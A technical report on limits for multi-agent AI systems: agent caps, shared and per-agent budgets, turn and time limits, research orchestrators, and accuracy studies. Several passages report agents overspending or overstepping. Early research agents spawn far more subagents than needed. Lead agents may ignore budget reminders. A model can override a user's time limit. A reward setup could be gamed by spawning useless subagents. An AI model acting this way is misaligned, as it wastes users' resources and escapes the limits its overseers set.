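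Relaunching a stopped run can also repeat work. Claude Code reuses the results of completed agents only up to the first one that failed. If 1,000 agents started in order and the 100th failed, a relaunch would reuse 99 results and run the other 901 again, even if most of them had finished.

### Lists that need more than 1,000 agents

A list of 2,000 files is within the 4,096-item limit, but with one agent per file it needs twice the 1,000 agents a run may start. Anthropic doesn't document what happens when a script tries to start the 1,001st agent.

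If an agent stalls on all six attempts, the rules for other failures suggest that the outcome depends on how the script called it. Inside `parallel()` or `pipeline()`, the run would continue with `null` in place of that agent's result. If the script called the agent directly and was waiting for its answer, the run would end with an error.

Claude Code may also return `null` for each agent beyond the total cap. An audit of 2,000 files would then use one agent to list the files and 999 to audit them, leaving 1,001 `null` values. Anthropic's sample script removes `null` values before it returns the results, so the user would get a report on about half the files with no sign that the rest were missing. The limit on items is meant to prevent this kind of silent loss.

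Claude Code might instead end the whole run with an error. That would be less convenient, but the user would know that the audit was incomplete.

A list with far fewer than 1,000 items can also exceed the 1,000-agent total, because a script may start several agents for each item. If every file needs a translator and two reviewers, 333 files use 999 agents, and 400 files would exceed the limit by 200.

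The safest approach is to divide a large job into several runs, each with its own limit of 1,000 agents. A user could audit 2,000 files in three runs of about 667, which would leave room for other agents. The script should also compare the number of results with the number of files before it removes `null` values. However, the cap does little to limit a whole session, since three runs can use up to 3,000 agents.

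### Codex's pool of threads

Codex runs each subagent in its own conversation, called a thread. In May 2026, it allowed up to six subagent threads to be open at once across the whole agent tree by default. The default has changed several times, and so has the way Codex counts threads.

| Version or date | Default | Does the main thread count? |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Before change #9855 | No cap | Not applicable |
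| Change #9855 | 12 | No |
| Newer multi-agent version, 27 April 2026 | 4 | Yes, which leaves 3 subagents |
| Standard version, May 2026 | 6 | No |
| Documentation of September 2026 | Codex chooses | No |

*feat: cap number of agents (#9855)* introduced the first cap and also limited nesting to one layer. Its description reads "Max 12 sub-agents in total", but the code limits how many run at once, since it can free slots for other agents.

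Codex reserves a slot before it starts an agent and releases it if it abandons the start. This order matters when a model requests several agents at the same time. If the program only checked for a free slot and counted the agent later, two requests could both take the last slot. Counters that developers add to LangGraph or the OpenAI Agents SDK can fail this way.

The April figure comes from a change by the developer jif-oai in *Commit Graph* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's record of code changes. The change gave the newer version of Codex's multi-agent tools a separate thread limit that counted the main thread. jif-oai tested it by setting the limit to three and asking Codex to start four agents. Two started, and the other two failed with the message "agent thread limit reached". Codex then offered to check whether the first two had finished and close them if necessary.

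In the same month, OpenAI added the configured cap to the spawn tool's description in the newer version, so the model can plan within the cap instead of discovering it through an error.

By September, OpenAI had renamed the general setting from `agents.max_threads` to `agents.max_concurrent_threads_per_session`, though the old name still works. The new name is almost the same as that of the April setting, which counted the main thread. The September setting doesn't count it, so a value of 8 allows eight subagents instead of seven.

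The September documentation gives no default number, so users who need a predictable cap should set one. Its two sample configurations use 8 and 6.

### Finished agents that keep their places

The cap in the OpenAI guide from May applies to all open Codex threads, including idle ones, and a thread can stay open after its agent has finished. If six subagents have reported but their threads are still open, a request for a seventh may fail. According to the guide, users can ask Codex to close completed threads.

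In the forum thread *Sub Agent Limit Bug*, a user describes a possible example of this. After about 1,400 turns in 30 hours, Codex would start only two subagents instead of the usual six, with the same error as in jif-oai's test. Waiting 12 hours made no difference, but restarting the editor and opening a new session brought the number back to six. Four threads may have stayed open, or Codex may have failed to release their places. Waiting wouldn't help in either case, since Codex doesn't free a place just because time has passed.

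OpenAI's API has a separate cap that counts agents differently. *The Responses API Multi-Agent Beta* (Vaughan, 2026) describes `max_concurrent_subagents`, which defaults to three and limits how many subagents can be active at once across the whole tree. An idle subagent wouldn't count toward that limit. Vaughan distinguishes this setting from Codex's thread cap, which is in the user's configuration file.

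The developer sets the interface's cap for each request. For a task that compares two software releases, OpenAI sets it to 2 and asks for one subagent per release. If either subagent tried to start subagents of its own, those would count toward the same cap.

In May 2026, Codex had an experimental tool, `spawn_agents_on_csv`, that started one worker for each row of a table. Users could limit how many workers ran at once with `max_concurrency`, and the general thread cap also applied. With six threads, 300 rows would run in 50 batches and take a little over four hours at five minutes per row. OpenAI's guide doesn't mention a limit on the number of rows.

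### Shared pools and limits per parent

OpenClaw's main limit on fan-out allows each agent five active children at a time by default, at any depth where it can start agents. In Codex, all the agents share a pool of six places by default.

Suppose both products allow two layers of subagents. In OpenClaw, the main agent can start five coordinators, and each can start five workers, for a total of 30 active subagents. In Codex, no more than six subagents can be active in total. If the main agent starts five coordinators, there is room for only one worker, and four of the coordinators have to do their own work.

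The table compares the two rules at their default values. The last column adds OpenClaw's separate cap of eight subagents running at once.

| Layers of subagents | Open in a shared pool of six | Active with five per parent | Executing in OpenClaw |
| -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 30 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 155 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 3,905 | 8 |

With one layer, OpenClaw's rule is slightly stricter than Codex's. With each added layer, OpenClaw's limit per parent allows about five times as many agents, while Codex's shared pool still holds six. Raising Codex's depth limit therefore changes only how those six agents are arranged.

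A limit per parent also divides the work more evenly. In a shared pool, the first coordinator to act can take all the remaining places. In OpenClaw, one coordinator's children don't count against another's limit. The drawback is that each added coordinator makes room for five more agents.

OpenClaw's `maxConcurrent` setting keeps this growth from overloading the system by letting only eight subagents run at a time. If 30 subagents are active, at least 22 must be waiting, either for a free slot or for their children. Suppose the five coordinators take up no slots while they wait for reports, and each of the 25 workers needs five minutes. The workers then run in four batches and finish in 20 minutes.

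If the coordinators instead keep running while they wait, they would take five of the eight places and leave three for the workers, who would then need nine batches, or 45 minutes. With eight such coordinators, no worker could run.

This is probably one reason why OpenClaw advises agents to start their children once and wait for a message that they have finished. An agent that instead checks on them repeatedly, for example in a loop that runs a sleep command between checks, is still executing.

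The limit per parent depends on an accurate list of which children are still active. Old records could make finished children look active again after a restart, so OpenClaw leaves outdated links between parents and children out of its lists. A user can clear unfinished work by resetting the conversation, which cancels the subagents that belong to it. If OpenClaw can't cancel all of them, it reports a failure and leaves the conversation in place so the user can try again.

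Users can set the number of children per agent from 1 to 20. At 20, two layers allow 420 active subagents, and five layers allow about 3.4 million. Only eight could execute at once unless the user also changed that cap, so almost all of them would be waiting.

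## Budgets of tokens, money and time

A budget directly limits total usage, in tokens, money or time, whereas a concurrency cap only slows it. How well a budget works depends mostly on whether the whole agent tree shares one or each agent has its own.

### One budget for the tree or one for each agent

Suppose a user sets a budget of $5, and every agent above the bottom layer starts five others. The table shows the most each tree can spend, not counting requests already under way when the money runs out.

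| Layers of subagents | Agents, including the lead | Limit with $5 per agent | Limit with $5 shared | Average share of the $5 |
| -: | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 1 | 6 | $30 | $5 | 83 cents |
| 2 | 31 | $155 | $5 | 16 cents |
| 3 | 156 | $780 | $5 | 3 cents |
| 5 | 3,906 | $19,530 | $5 | 0.1 cents |

When each agent has its own budget, the limit for the whole tree is that budget times the number of agents, so total spending is unlimited unless the number of agents is also limited.

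With a shared budget, the framework checks one total before each model request. Let B be the budget, c the most that one request can cost, and p the number of requests that can be under way at once. When the framework lets the last request through, the finished requests have cost less than B, and at most p requests are under way, including that last one. Total spending therefore stays below

B + p × c.

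This limit depends on the number of agents running at once, through p, but not on the depth of the tree or the total number of agents. If 20 agents running at once each send requests that cost up to 25 cents, spending under a $5 budget could reach almost $10. A lower concurrency cap therefore also makes a spending cap more precise.

A shared budget may run out before a large tree has formed. If each agent's first request costs eight cents, $5 pays only for the first requests of 62 agents, so the tree with 156 agents would never be complete.

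A framework can also combine several budgets. Docker's software for running agents has a budget for the whole run and separate named budgets, and it stops the run when any of them is used up. AutoGen's token and time rules apply to one team of agents. CrewAI's request limit only slows agents down.

### What `--max-budget-usd` covers

Claude Code has a spending budget for print mode, in which a script runs it without an interactive session. The command `claude -p --max-budget-usd 5.00` sets the budget to $5. There is no budget by default. Anthropic's *CLI reference* states that spending by subagents counts toward the budget.

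According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, when spending reaches the cap, Claude Code refuses to start more subagents and returns the error `Budget limit reached`. It also stops background subagents that are still running and ends the run with an error. If the main conversation and four background subagents have each spent $1 of a $5 budget, all four subagents stop, even if one was about to finish.

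Before version 2.1.217, released on 21 July 2026, background subagents could keep running and adding costs after a run reached its cap. The release notes in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.217* list the change as a bug fix, and Anthropic's *Week 30 · July 20–24, 2026* (2026) announced that the cap now applied to subagents. Subagents' costs probably already counted toward the cap in older versions, because Anthropic lists version 2.1.217 as a requirement only for blocking and stopping subagents.

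The budget covers a single run. Anthropic's *Track cost and usage* explains that spending from earlier runs doesn't count when a program resumes a session, and that the `/clear` command resets the budget. A script that resumes the same session every night with a $5 cap can therefore spend about $150 in a month. Since version 2.1.277, the cost that Claude Code reports has included the session's earlier runs, so the third night's result might show $12 even though no run had reached its $5 cap.

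### How far spending can pass the cap

Before the July change, LinuxJedi tested the option in *When the Docs Fall Short* by setting a one-cent cap and asking for a 2,000-word essay on bees. Claude Code returned a budget error, but the run had already cost 8.4 cents. The model had written only 48 tokens, so nearly all of the cost came from about 31,800 input tokens, most of which must have been Claude Code's own instructions and tool descriptions.

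According to LinuxJedi, Claude Code adds up the cost and compares it with the cap only after each response. It therefore could not stop the first request, which alone cost more than the cap. The overshoot was more than seven times the cap but only 7.4 cents, which would hardly matter with a $5 budget and one agent.

Parallel subagents can make the overshoot larger. Anthropic advises users to leave headroom. It gives a maximum overshoot for its hosted agent service but not for Claude Code. In an Anthropic example from July 2026, a session on the hosted service spent 12 cents despite a 10-cent cap.

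The two products also measure spending differently. Claude Code estimates costs locally on the user's computer, using a price table included with the software, so the estimate can be wrong if prices change or the table lacks a model. The hosted service applies public list prices to everything the session uses, including web searches at $10 per 1,000 and running time at $0.08 per hour. Anthropic notes that a customer with a discount may be billed less than the session's recorded cost.

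A developer has to set the hosted budget when creating the session and can't add one later. When the session reaches its cap, it still accepts the results of tool calls already made, but it rejects new messages until someone raises or removes the cap. A developer can also attach a budget to a deployment, which starts sessions automatically. Each session gets its own copy of the budget, so 100 sessions with a $20 budget can spend $2,000 in total.

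For developers who track spending in their own code, Claude Code's results include subagents in the `total_cost_usd` field but not in `usage`. On a budget error, `usage` also leaves out the response that crossed the cap. In LinuxJedi's test, `usage` showed zero tokens after such an error.

### Turn limits on single subagents

Claude Code can limit turns for a whole run with `--max-turns`, or for one kind of subagent with `maxTurns` in its definition. A run has no turn limit by default. In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, an agent runs some tests in its first turn, reads two files in its second, fixes the bug and reruns the tests in its third, and reports in its fourth. The run's limit counts only the three turns with tool calls. With a limit of two, the agent would stop before it edited anything. The OpenAI Agents SDK would count all four turns.

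When a subagent reaches `maxTurns`, Claude Code returns the output it has produced so far to the agent that started it. Since version 2.1.246, Claude Code has marked this output as partial. Without the mark, that agent could mistake a review of half the files for a complete one.

Claude can resume the subagent with its full history. The turn count almost certainly starts again, though Anthropic's documentation doesn't state this directly. Anthropic describes resuming as "a new run of the agent under the same ID" and recommends it for subagents that stopped at the limit, which would have no turns left if the old count still applied. With a limit of 20, a subagent that Claude resumes four times could therefore take 100 turns.

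Turn limits help catch a stuck subagent, because its parent gets the partial output and can decide whether to continue. They are a poor substitute for a budget, since Claude decides how often to resume a subagent and how many others to start.

### Usage limits and stalled agents in workflows

Claude subscriptions have usage limits that apply to the whole account. LinuxJedi describes one that resets every five hours and another that resets every week. Subagents count toward the same limits as the main conversation, so a workflow with hundreds of agents can reach them quickly.

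Since version 2.1.271, a workflow can pause when it reaches a usage limit. The affected agents wait, no new ones start, and the run continues by itself shortly after the limit resets. In older versions, the affected agents failed. A run pauses only if all of these conditions hold:

- The user is in an interactive session and has signed in with a Claude subscription.
- The setting `autoContinueAtUsageLimit` is on.
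- The limit resets within 24 hours, which a weekly limit may not.
- The run has paused fewer than two times so far.

Suppose a large migration starts at the beginning of a five-hour period and uses up each allowance in an hour. It pauses at hour one, resumes at hour five, pauses at hour six and resumes at hour ten. When it reaches the limit a third time, at hour 11, the affected agents fail. The run can therefore use three allowances without help from the user. In print mode, the same migration wouldn't pause, so agents would begin to fail after the first hour.

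A workflow agent that stalls, or stops producing output, gets at most five restarts, including any that the user requests. Anthropic explains that the new attempt doesn't receive the old one's transcript, but files the old attempt changed stay changed. If an agent stalled after renaming a function in six of ten files, the new attempt would start with a half-finished edit and no record of why it was made.

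Tokens from stalled attempts count toward the run's total. If an agent uses 40,000 tokens before each stall, six attempts use 240,000 tokens and produce no result.

Waiting for a tool or a usage limit doesn't count as stalling, so a slow test suite shouldn't cause a restart. If an agent's own work keeps it silent for a long time, a developer can give it more time with `stallMs`, for example 30 minutes. Changing `stallMs` doesn't help when the connection to the model is lost, because a separate timeout covers that case.

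### Codex's shared token budget

Codex has a token budget shared by a main agent and all its subagents in a single run, according to OpenAI developer rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] add rollout token budget configuration (1/N)*. OpenAI released it in version 0.142.0 on 22 June 2026, according to Vaughan in *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*. It is off by default, and a user who turns it on has to set the limit.

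The budget can weight the tokens a model reads differently from those it writes. Both weights are 1.0 by default. In rka-oai's example, the limit is 100,000 tokens and the weight for reading is 0.1. A request that reads 30,000 tokens and writes 1,000 uses 4,000 tokens of the budget, so the tree can make 25 such requests. With the default weights, each request would use 31,000 tokens, and the fourth would exceed the limit.

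Giving a lower weight to the tokens a model reads brings the count closer to the real cost, because the tokens it writes usually cost more. But the settings in rka-oai's change don't include a weight for each model, so a thousand tokens from a cheap model use as much of the budget as a thousand from an expensive one. A token budget therefore isn't a reliable limit on spending when subagents run on different models.

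Codex updates the total after each response. *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that threads already waiting for a response get to finish it, but Codex then aborts their turns if the budget has run out. As with Anthropic's hosted service, how far usage exceeds the budget depends on how many agents are running. Aborting disrupts the work more than a pause would, because the lead agent may be cut off before it has combined its subagents' results.

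Codex tries to avoid this by adding reminders of the remaining budget to the model's context. In rka-oai's version, the reminders appear by default whenever the tree uses another 10% of the limit. *Rollout Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a later option for users to list the amounts at which reminders appear. The reminders are advisory, so a lead agent may ignore them and start another round of research with its last tokens.

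Users can set the shared budget alongside a separate, older token budget for each thread, according to *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026). A main agent and six subagents with 50,000 tokens each could use 350,000 in total. A shared limit of 100,000 would stop them much earlier, and the per-thread limit would still prevent any one subagent from using more than about half of the shared amount.

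### Time limits

A time limit can also apply to each agent or to the whole run. In May 2026, Codex gave each worker in a `spawn_agents_on_csv` batch 30 minutes by default. With one worker per row and six running at a time, a 300-row table could take up to 25 hours and use up to 150 hours of worker time.

Users could change the default with `agents.job_max_runtime_seconds`, but according to OpenAI's guide, a `max_runtime_seconds` value in the tool call took precedence. The model writes that call, so it could choose a longer time than the user had set. The September edition of the guide doesn't list the setting, so users should check that it still works. If a worker ended without reporting a result, Codex marked its row with an error, which should make a timeout visible in the output file.

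Docker's `max_time` is a shared limit on the total time that agents spend working, excluding time the session spends waiting for the user. Ten agents that work in parallel for one minute therefore use ten minutes of the limit. An ordinary deadline would count that as one minute, so a run could do more work by starting more agents at once.

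## Research systems in which a lead agent chooses the number of workers

Caps and budgets limit how much an agent tree can do, but the number of agents must still be chosen for each question. This is hard for research questions because nobody knows how much searching one needs until some of it has been done. In Anthropic's Research feature, a lead agent chooses the number with guidance from its prompt. In Claude Code's `/deep-research` command, a script mostly determines the number. Moonshot trained its Kimi model to choose, and LangChain's research agent lets the model choose within limits the developer sets.

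### How Anthropic's Research feature works

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how the company's Claude assistant answered research questions in June 2025:

1. The lead agent thinks through the question and saves a plan to a separate memory. It needs this copy because the system truncates its context once it passes 200,000 tokens.
2. It starts several subagents in parallel, usually three to five, and gives each a part of the question.
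3. Each subagent searches, judges the results, searches again where it sees a gap, and reports back.
4. The lead agent combines the reports and decides whether it needs more research. If it does, it can start more subagents or change its strategy.
5. Once the lead agent has enough, a separate citation agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

The fourth step makes the total number of subagents hard to predict. A lead agent that starts four subagents in its first round and three in each of two later rounds uses ten in total, but never more than four at once. Anthropic's diagram of the process shows two subagents, but its description allows "any number".

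Early versions of Anthropic's research system ran searches one after another, which was slow. Anthropic then let the lead agent start its subagents in parallel and let each subagent use three or more tools at once. These changes cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions.

### Too many workers for simple questions

Anthropic's early agents sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. Others kept searching for sources that didn't exist, or continued after they had found enough. Anthropic concluded that agents are poor at judging how much effort a task needs, so it added rules about effort to the prompt.

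| Kind of question | Agents | Tool calls per agent |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Simple fact | 1 | 3–10 |
| Direct comparison | 2–4 subagents | 10–15 |
| Complex research | More than 10 subagents | Not specified |

A comparison under these rules takes 20 to 60 tool calls. Fifty subagents making only three calls each would use 150 calls to look up one fact.

Anthropic also published example prompts from the system, with slightly different numbers. They suggest one subagent for a simple query and five to ten for a highly complex one, and they tell the lead agent never to create more than 20 "unless strictly necessary". This limit is advisory because the lead agent decides what is necessary. The subagents' prompt limits each subagent to 20 tool calls and warns that the system will terminate any that exceed this, which suggests that code enforces the limit. Anthropic presents its rules on the number of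 subagents only as prompt text. It mentions "explicit guardrails" against agents spiralling out of control, but does not say whether these are more than instructions.

Even the right number of subagents can waste work if their tasks overlap. Anthropic's lead agent at first gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, a subagent studied the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. To fix this, Anthropic had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries.

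### What Anthropic's evaluation measured

Anthropic compared a Claude Opus 4 lead agent with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents against a single Claude Opus 4 agent. The multi-agent system did 90.2% better on the company's internal research evaluation. Anthropic doesn't give the two scores, but the 90.2% must be a relative gain unless the single agent scored 9.8% or less. An increase from 40% to 76%, for example, would be a relative gain of about 90%.

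The gain was largest on questions that divide into independent parts. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided the companies among its agents and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

Anthropic used a language model to grade answers on factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and sensible use of tools. The model gave each answer a score from 0 to 1 and a pass or fail. Human testers caught problems it missed, such as agents choosing pages written to rank well in search engines over academic papers. Anthropic began testing with about 20 questions but doesn't say how many it used for the 90.2% result.

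The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of having several agents from the benefit of using more tokens. In Anthropic's data, a single agent used about four times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many, so the multi-agent system used nearly four times as many as the single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". Setting the cap on workers too low may therefore reduce the quality of answers as well as their cost.

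### A script in place of the lead agent

Claude Code's `/deep-research` command is a dynamic workflow, so a script controls which agents start next. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) gives three reasons for moving a plan out of the model's context. On long tasks, Claude sometimes stops early, for instance after 35 of 50 items in a security review. It also tends to favour its own findings when it checks them, and it loses details of the original goal as the conversation gets longer. A script goes through the whole list and can assign the checking to agents that didn't produce the findings.

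*Trying Dynamic Workflow in Claude Code* reproduces an early version of the script, which runs five phases:

- **Scope:** one agent divides the question into search queries. Its prompt asks for five, but the script accepts three to six.
- **Search:** one agent per query returns up to six web pages and rates the relevance of each.
- **Fetch:** the script removes duplicates, and one agent per remaining page extracts up to five claims, each with a supporting quotation.
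- **Verify:** the script ranks the claims by importance and source quality and keeps the top 25. Three agents then try to refute each one, and two refutations are enough to reject it.
- **Synthesize:** one agent merges the surviving claims into a report.

The models still have some influence on the number of agents. The scope agent chooses the number of queries, within the permitted range. The search agents can also cause the script to exceed its limit of 15 pages, because after 15 it drops only pages rated medium or low and still fetches any rated high. If six searches each returned six pages, all rated high and with no duplicates, the script would fetch all 36.

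Two users published the number of agents in each phase. Balic, in *An autopsy of Claude Code's deep research*, asked whether LoRA, which adapts a model with less computing power than full retraining, works as well for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Evan-dong, in *Claude Code Dynamic Workflows*, asked about an AI project in medical imaging and its competitors. The last row gives the maximum number of agents the early script can start.

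| Run | Scope | Search | Fetch | Verify | Synthesize | Total |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Balic | 1 | 5 | 16 | 75 | 1 | 98 |
| Evan-dong | 1 | 6 | 28 | 75 | 1 | 111 |
| Maximum | 1 | 6 | 36 | 75 | 1 | 119 |

A figure of 199 agents for a single `/deep-research` run therefore can't come from this version of the script, unless it includes agents that stalled and restarted. A later version of the script or a workflow that Claude wrote for the task could reach that number.

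Most of the agents are verifiers, and the cap of 25 claims limits their number. Balic's run extracted 77 claims. Checking all of them would have taken 231 verifiers and raised the total from 98 agents to 254.

That run took about 13 minutes and used 2.36 million tokens, or about 24,000 per agent. Balic didn't record the split between input and output tokens. At the list prices Balic gives for Claude Opus 4.8, $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the run would cost between $12 and $59 before any discount for cached input.

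Anthropic also gives Claude a guideline for how many agents to aim for in a workflow. The default is fewer than 10, or fewer than 5 on the cheapest paid plan, and the largest setting other than "unrestricted" is fewer than 50. But the guideline applies when Claude writes the workflow, and `/deep-research` is prewritten, so a user on the smallest setting could presumably still start about 100 agents with this one command.

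### Runs that ended without a report

In *I burned all my tokens researching how to save tokens*, Kotrys (2026) asked `/deep-research` a broad question about monitoring and reducing the cost of AI agents. The run used up the current allowance of a Claude Max 5x subscription in about 30 minutes. By then it had launched 111 agents and found 123 claims, but it had checked only 25 of the claims and hadn't written a report.

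Kotrys attributes the small number of checked claims, 25, to the usage limit. But the early script checks at most 25 claims, so the run had probably finished verifying and stopped before the last agent could write the report. The total of 111 agents supports this, because if 75 were verifiers, the other 36 would have run the first three phases, which is a normal number for this script. A larger allowance would probably have produced a report, but the other 98 claims would still not have been checked.

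The run was expensive partly because Kotrys had started it on Claude Fable 5, the most expensive model in the setup, and the subagents inherited it. Kotrys then built a replacement that uses Claude Sonnet 5 for searching, Claude Opus 4.8 for verifying and Fable 5 only for planning and settling disputes. It also passes some work to Codex and Google's Antigravity. The new system could run roughly ten times as long before any subscription reached its limit. Some of that gain comes from having three subscriptions instead of one.

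Failures during verification can also make a report misleading. The early script counts a failed verifier as an abstention and kills any claim with fewer than two completed votes. In Evan-dong's run, the script marked 17 of the 25 claims as killed, though verifiers had contradicted only two. The checks on the other 15 were incomplete, apparently because agents failed to return verdicts in the required format.

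If every verifier failed, for example because the account had reached its usage limit, the early script would reject all 25 claims and describe them in its summary as refuted, although no agent had checked any. Anthropic had corrected this by October 2026, and the report listed a claim as unverified if the verifiers couldn't check it.

Users can try to prevent an expensive run by including a token budget in the prompt. According to Anthropic, a phrase such as "use 10k tokens" caps a workflow's token use. That cap would suit only a very small workflow, since the average agent in Balic's run used more than 20,000 tokens.

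### One pass or several rounds

The early `/deep-research` script can't start more than 119 agents because it goes through its phases once. The disadvantage, as Balic points out, is that a searcher's findings can't change what the other agents search for. The script had no step for following up on gaps, so its report on LoRA included a caveat that the evidence for models with 70 billion parameters was thin. In Anthropic's Research feature, the lead agent could have started another subagent to look for more evidence.

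A single pass is enough for some hard questions. Balic also asked for the name of a five-kilometre race with "bubble gum" in its title, held at a former California amusement park. "Bubble gum" is a mishearing of Bubba Gump, the restaurant chain that the race belongs to. Four of the five searchers noticed this independently. The report named the race, explained the mistake and stated medium confidence.

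A user who wants several rounds can ask Claude to write a workflow that repeats its search until it finds nothing new, or can read the first report and run the command again with a narrower question. A second run on the gap in the LoRA evidence might start another 100 agents, whereas a lead agent might send only one.

### Kimi's agent swarm

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi K2.5 model, released in January 2026, to decide when to divide a task. Moonshot's technical report describes the method, parallel-agent reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

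The lead agent, which Moonshot calls the orchestrator, has one tool for creating a subagent with its own instructions and another for giving it a task. Training changes only the orchestrator. The subagents run on a fixed earlier version of the model. If both learned at once, it would be hard to tell which deserved credit for a good answer, because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show how well each subagent did.

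The score for each attempt has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The last part, r_perf, measures how well the system did the task. Alone, it might not teach the model to delegate, because a model used to working alone can end up doing everything itself, a failure Moonshot calls serial collapse. The first part therefore rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents. The orchestrator could collect that reward by starting many useless subagents, so r_finish rewards subtasks that the subagents complete.

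The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training. By the end, the orchestrator receives no reward for delegation itself, and using a subagent increases its reward only if the subagent improves the result or helps the system finish within its step limit.

Moonshot measures that allowance in critical steps, which count only the longest chain of work. Each stage of a run costs the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent in that stage:

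critical steps = Σₜ (S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t))

Here S_main(t) is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, and S_sub,i(t) is the number that subagent i takes. If the orchestrator takes one step to start five searchers, and they need 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 steps, the stage takes 1 + 8 = 9 critical steps, although the agents take 31 steps in total. Splitting the longest search into two parallel searches of four steps each lowers the critical-step count to 8, while splitting the shortest leaves it at 9.

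Training with this measure teaches the orchestrator to save time but doesn't limit the amount of work. Another 100 searchers with eight steps each would add 800 steps to the run but no critical steps. A limit on critical steps therefore doesn't limit the number of workers, much as a turn limit doesn't limit the number of tool calls when a model can make them in parallel.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls, an average of 15 calls per subagent in a full swarm. Its successor, Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, can use up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, an average of about 13 steps per subagent.

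On BrowseComp, Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6% as a single agent and 78.4% as a swarm. But a single agent that cleared old material from its context when the context filled up scored 74.9%, so most of the improvement didn't require subagents. On WideSearch, which tests the collection of many facts into a table, the swarm raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0% and reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. The training rewards this kind of speedup, but it doesn't mean that the swarm used fewer tokens.

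### LangChain's open research agent

LangChain's Open Deep Research is an open-source program built on LangGraph. Its lead agent, called the supervisor, receives a research brief and calls a tool named `ConductResearch` once for each topic it delegates. Each call starts a researcher, which searches the web and returns a summary of its findings. The supervisor reads the summaries and can start another round.

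The developer sets three limits. These are the defaults in the code that LangChain published in 2025:

| Setting | What it limits | Default |
| :- | :- | -: |
| `max_concurrent_research_units` | Researchers in one round | 5 |
| `max_researcher_iterations` | Rounds by the supervisor | 6 |
| `max_react_tool_calls` | Rounds of tool calls by one researcher | 10 |

Researchers don't have the `ConductResearch` tool, so the tree stops at depth 1. The supervisor can start at most 5 researchers in each of 6 rounds, or 30 in total, and together they can make up to 300 rounds of tool calls. Real runs should stay well below these limits, because a round in which the supervisor only uses its tool for writing down thoughts counts toward the six, and because, according to Balic, its prompt includes the instruction to "start with one sub-agent for most queries".

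The supervisor's prompt includes the first two limits so that the supervisor can plan around them, and the code enforces them if it tries to exceed them. If the supervisor asks for eight researchers in one round, the program starts the first five and returns an error for the other three, with a request to try again with five or fewer. The supervisor can ask for those three in the next round if it has any rounds left.

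When the supervisor runs out of rounds, the program passes the findings collected so far to a final model call that writes the report. That call doesn't count toward the supervisor's six rounds, so the user can still get an answer after all six are used.

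## Measured effects of depth and parallelism on accuracy and cost

Experiments partly support shallow trees and small teams, but none tests the default limits of Claude Code, Codex or OpenClaw. Adding agents tends to help when a task divides into independent parts and to hurt when each step depends on the one before. Extra layers have improved results for some models and tasks and worsened them for others.

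### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of task. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all more than a year old. The table shows average scores for a single agent and for a team with a lead agent, the structure closest to an agent tree, with the relative change in the last column.

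| Task | Single agent | Team with a lead | Change |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis suited a team of agents because one could study company filings, another news and regulation, and a third the effects on operations. A single agent had to do this research one search at a time.

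Crafting is sequential. A single agent makes a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into place and crafting the wall. The multi-agent team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents. The lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so the recipe and inventory agents added messages but no useful work.

With newer models, the effect of using multiple agents also depends on the type of task. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex's command-line program. On two coding benchmarks, three existing multi-agent methods all scored below a single agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, the single agent solved 76.7% of command-line tasks, while the three methods solved between 67.5% and 71.5%. On research and everyday tasks, most of the multi-agent methods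 scored higher than the single agent.

Yuan and colleagues explain this with a graph of the task, in which a line connects each step to every earlier step it depends on. A bridge is a line whose removal would split the graph in two. The work on the two sides of a bridge can go to different agents, because only one piece of information has to pass between them. Coding tasks had few bridges, while research and everyday tasks had more.

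Splitting a task at a bridge saves tokens because an agent rereads its history at every step. If each step adds c tokens, an agent that takes T steps rereads c × T(T − 1)/2 tokens. For 100 steps, that is 4,950c. Two agents with 50 steps each reread 1,225c each, plus at most 50c for the one result that crosses the bridge, so the total falls to at most 2,500c. This assumes someone knows where the bridges are before the work starts. If an agent splits a task where there is no bridge, a subagent may wait for information that never arrives.

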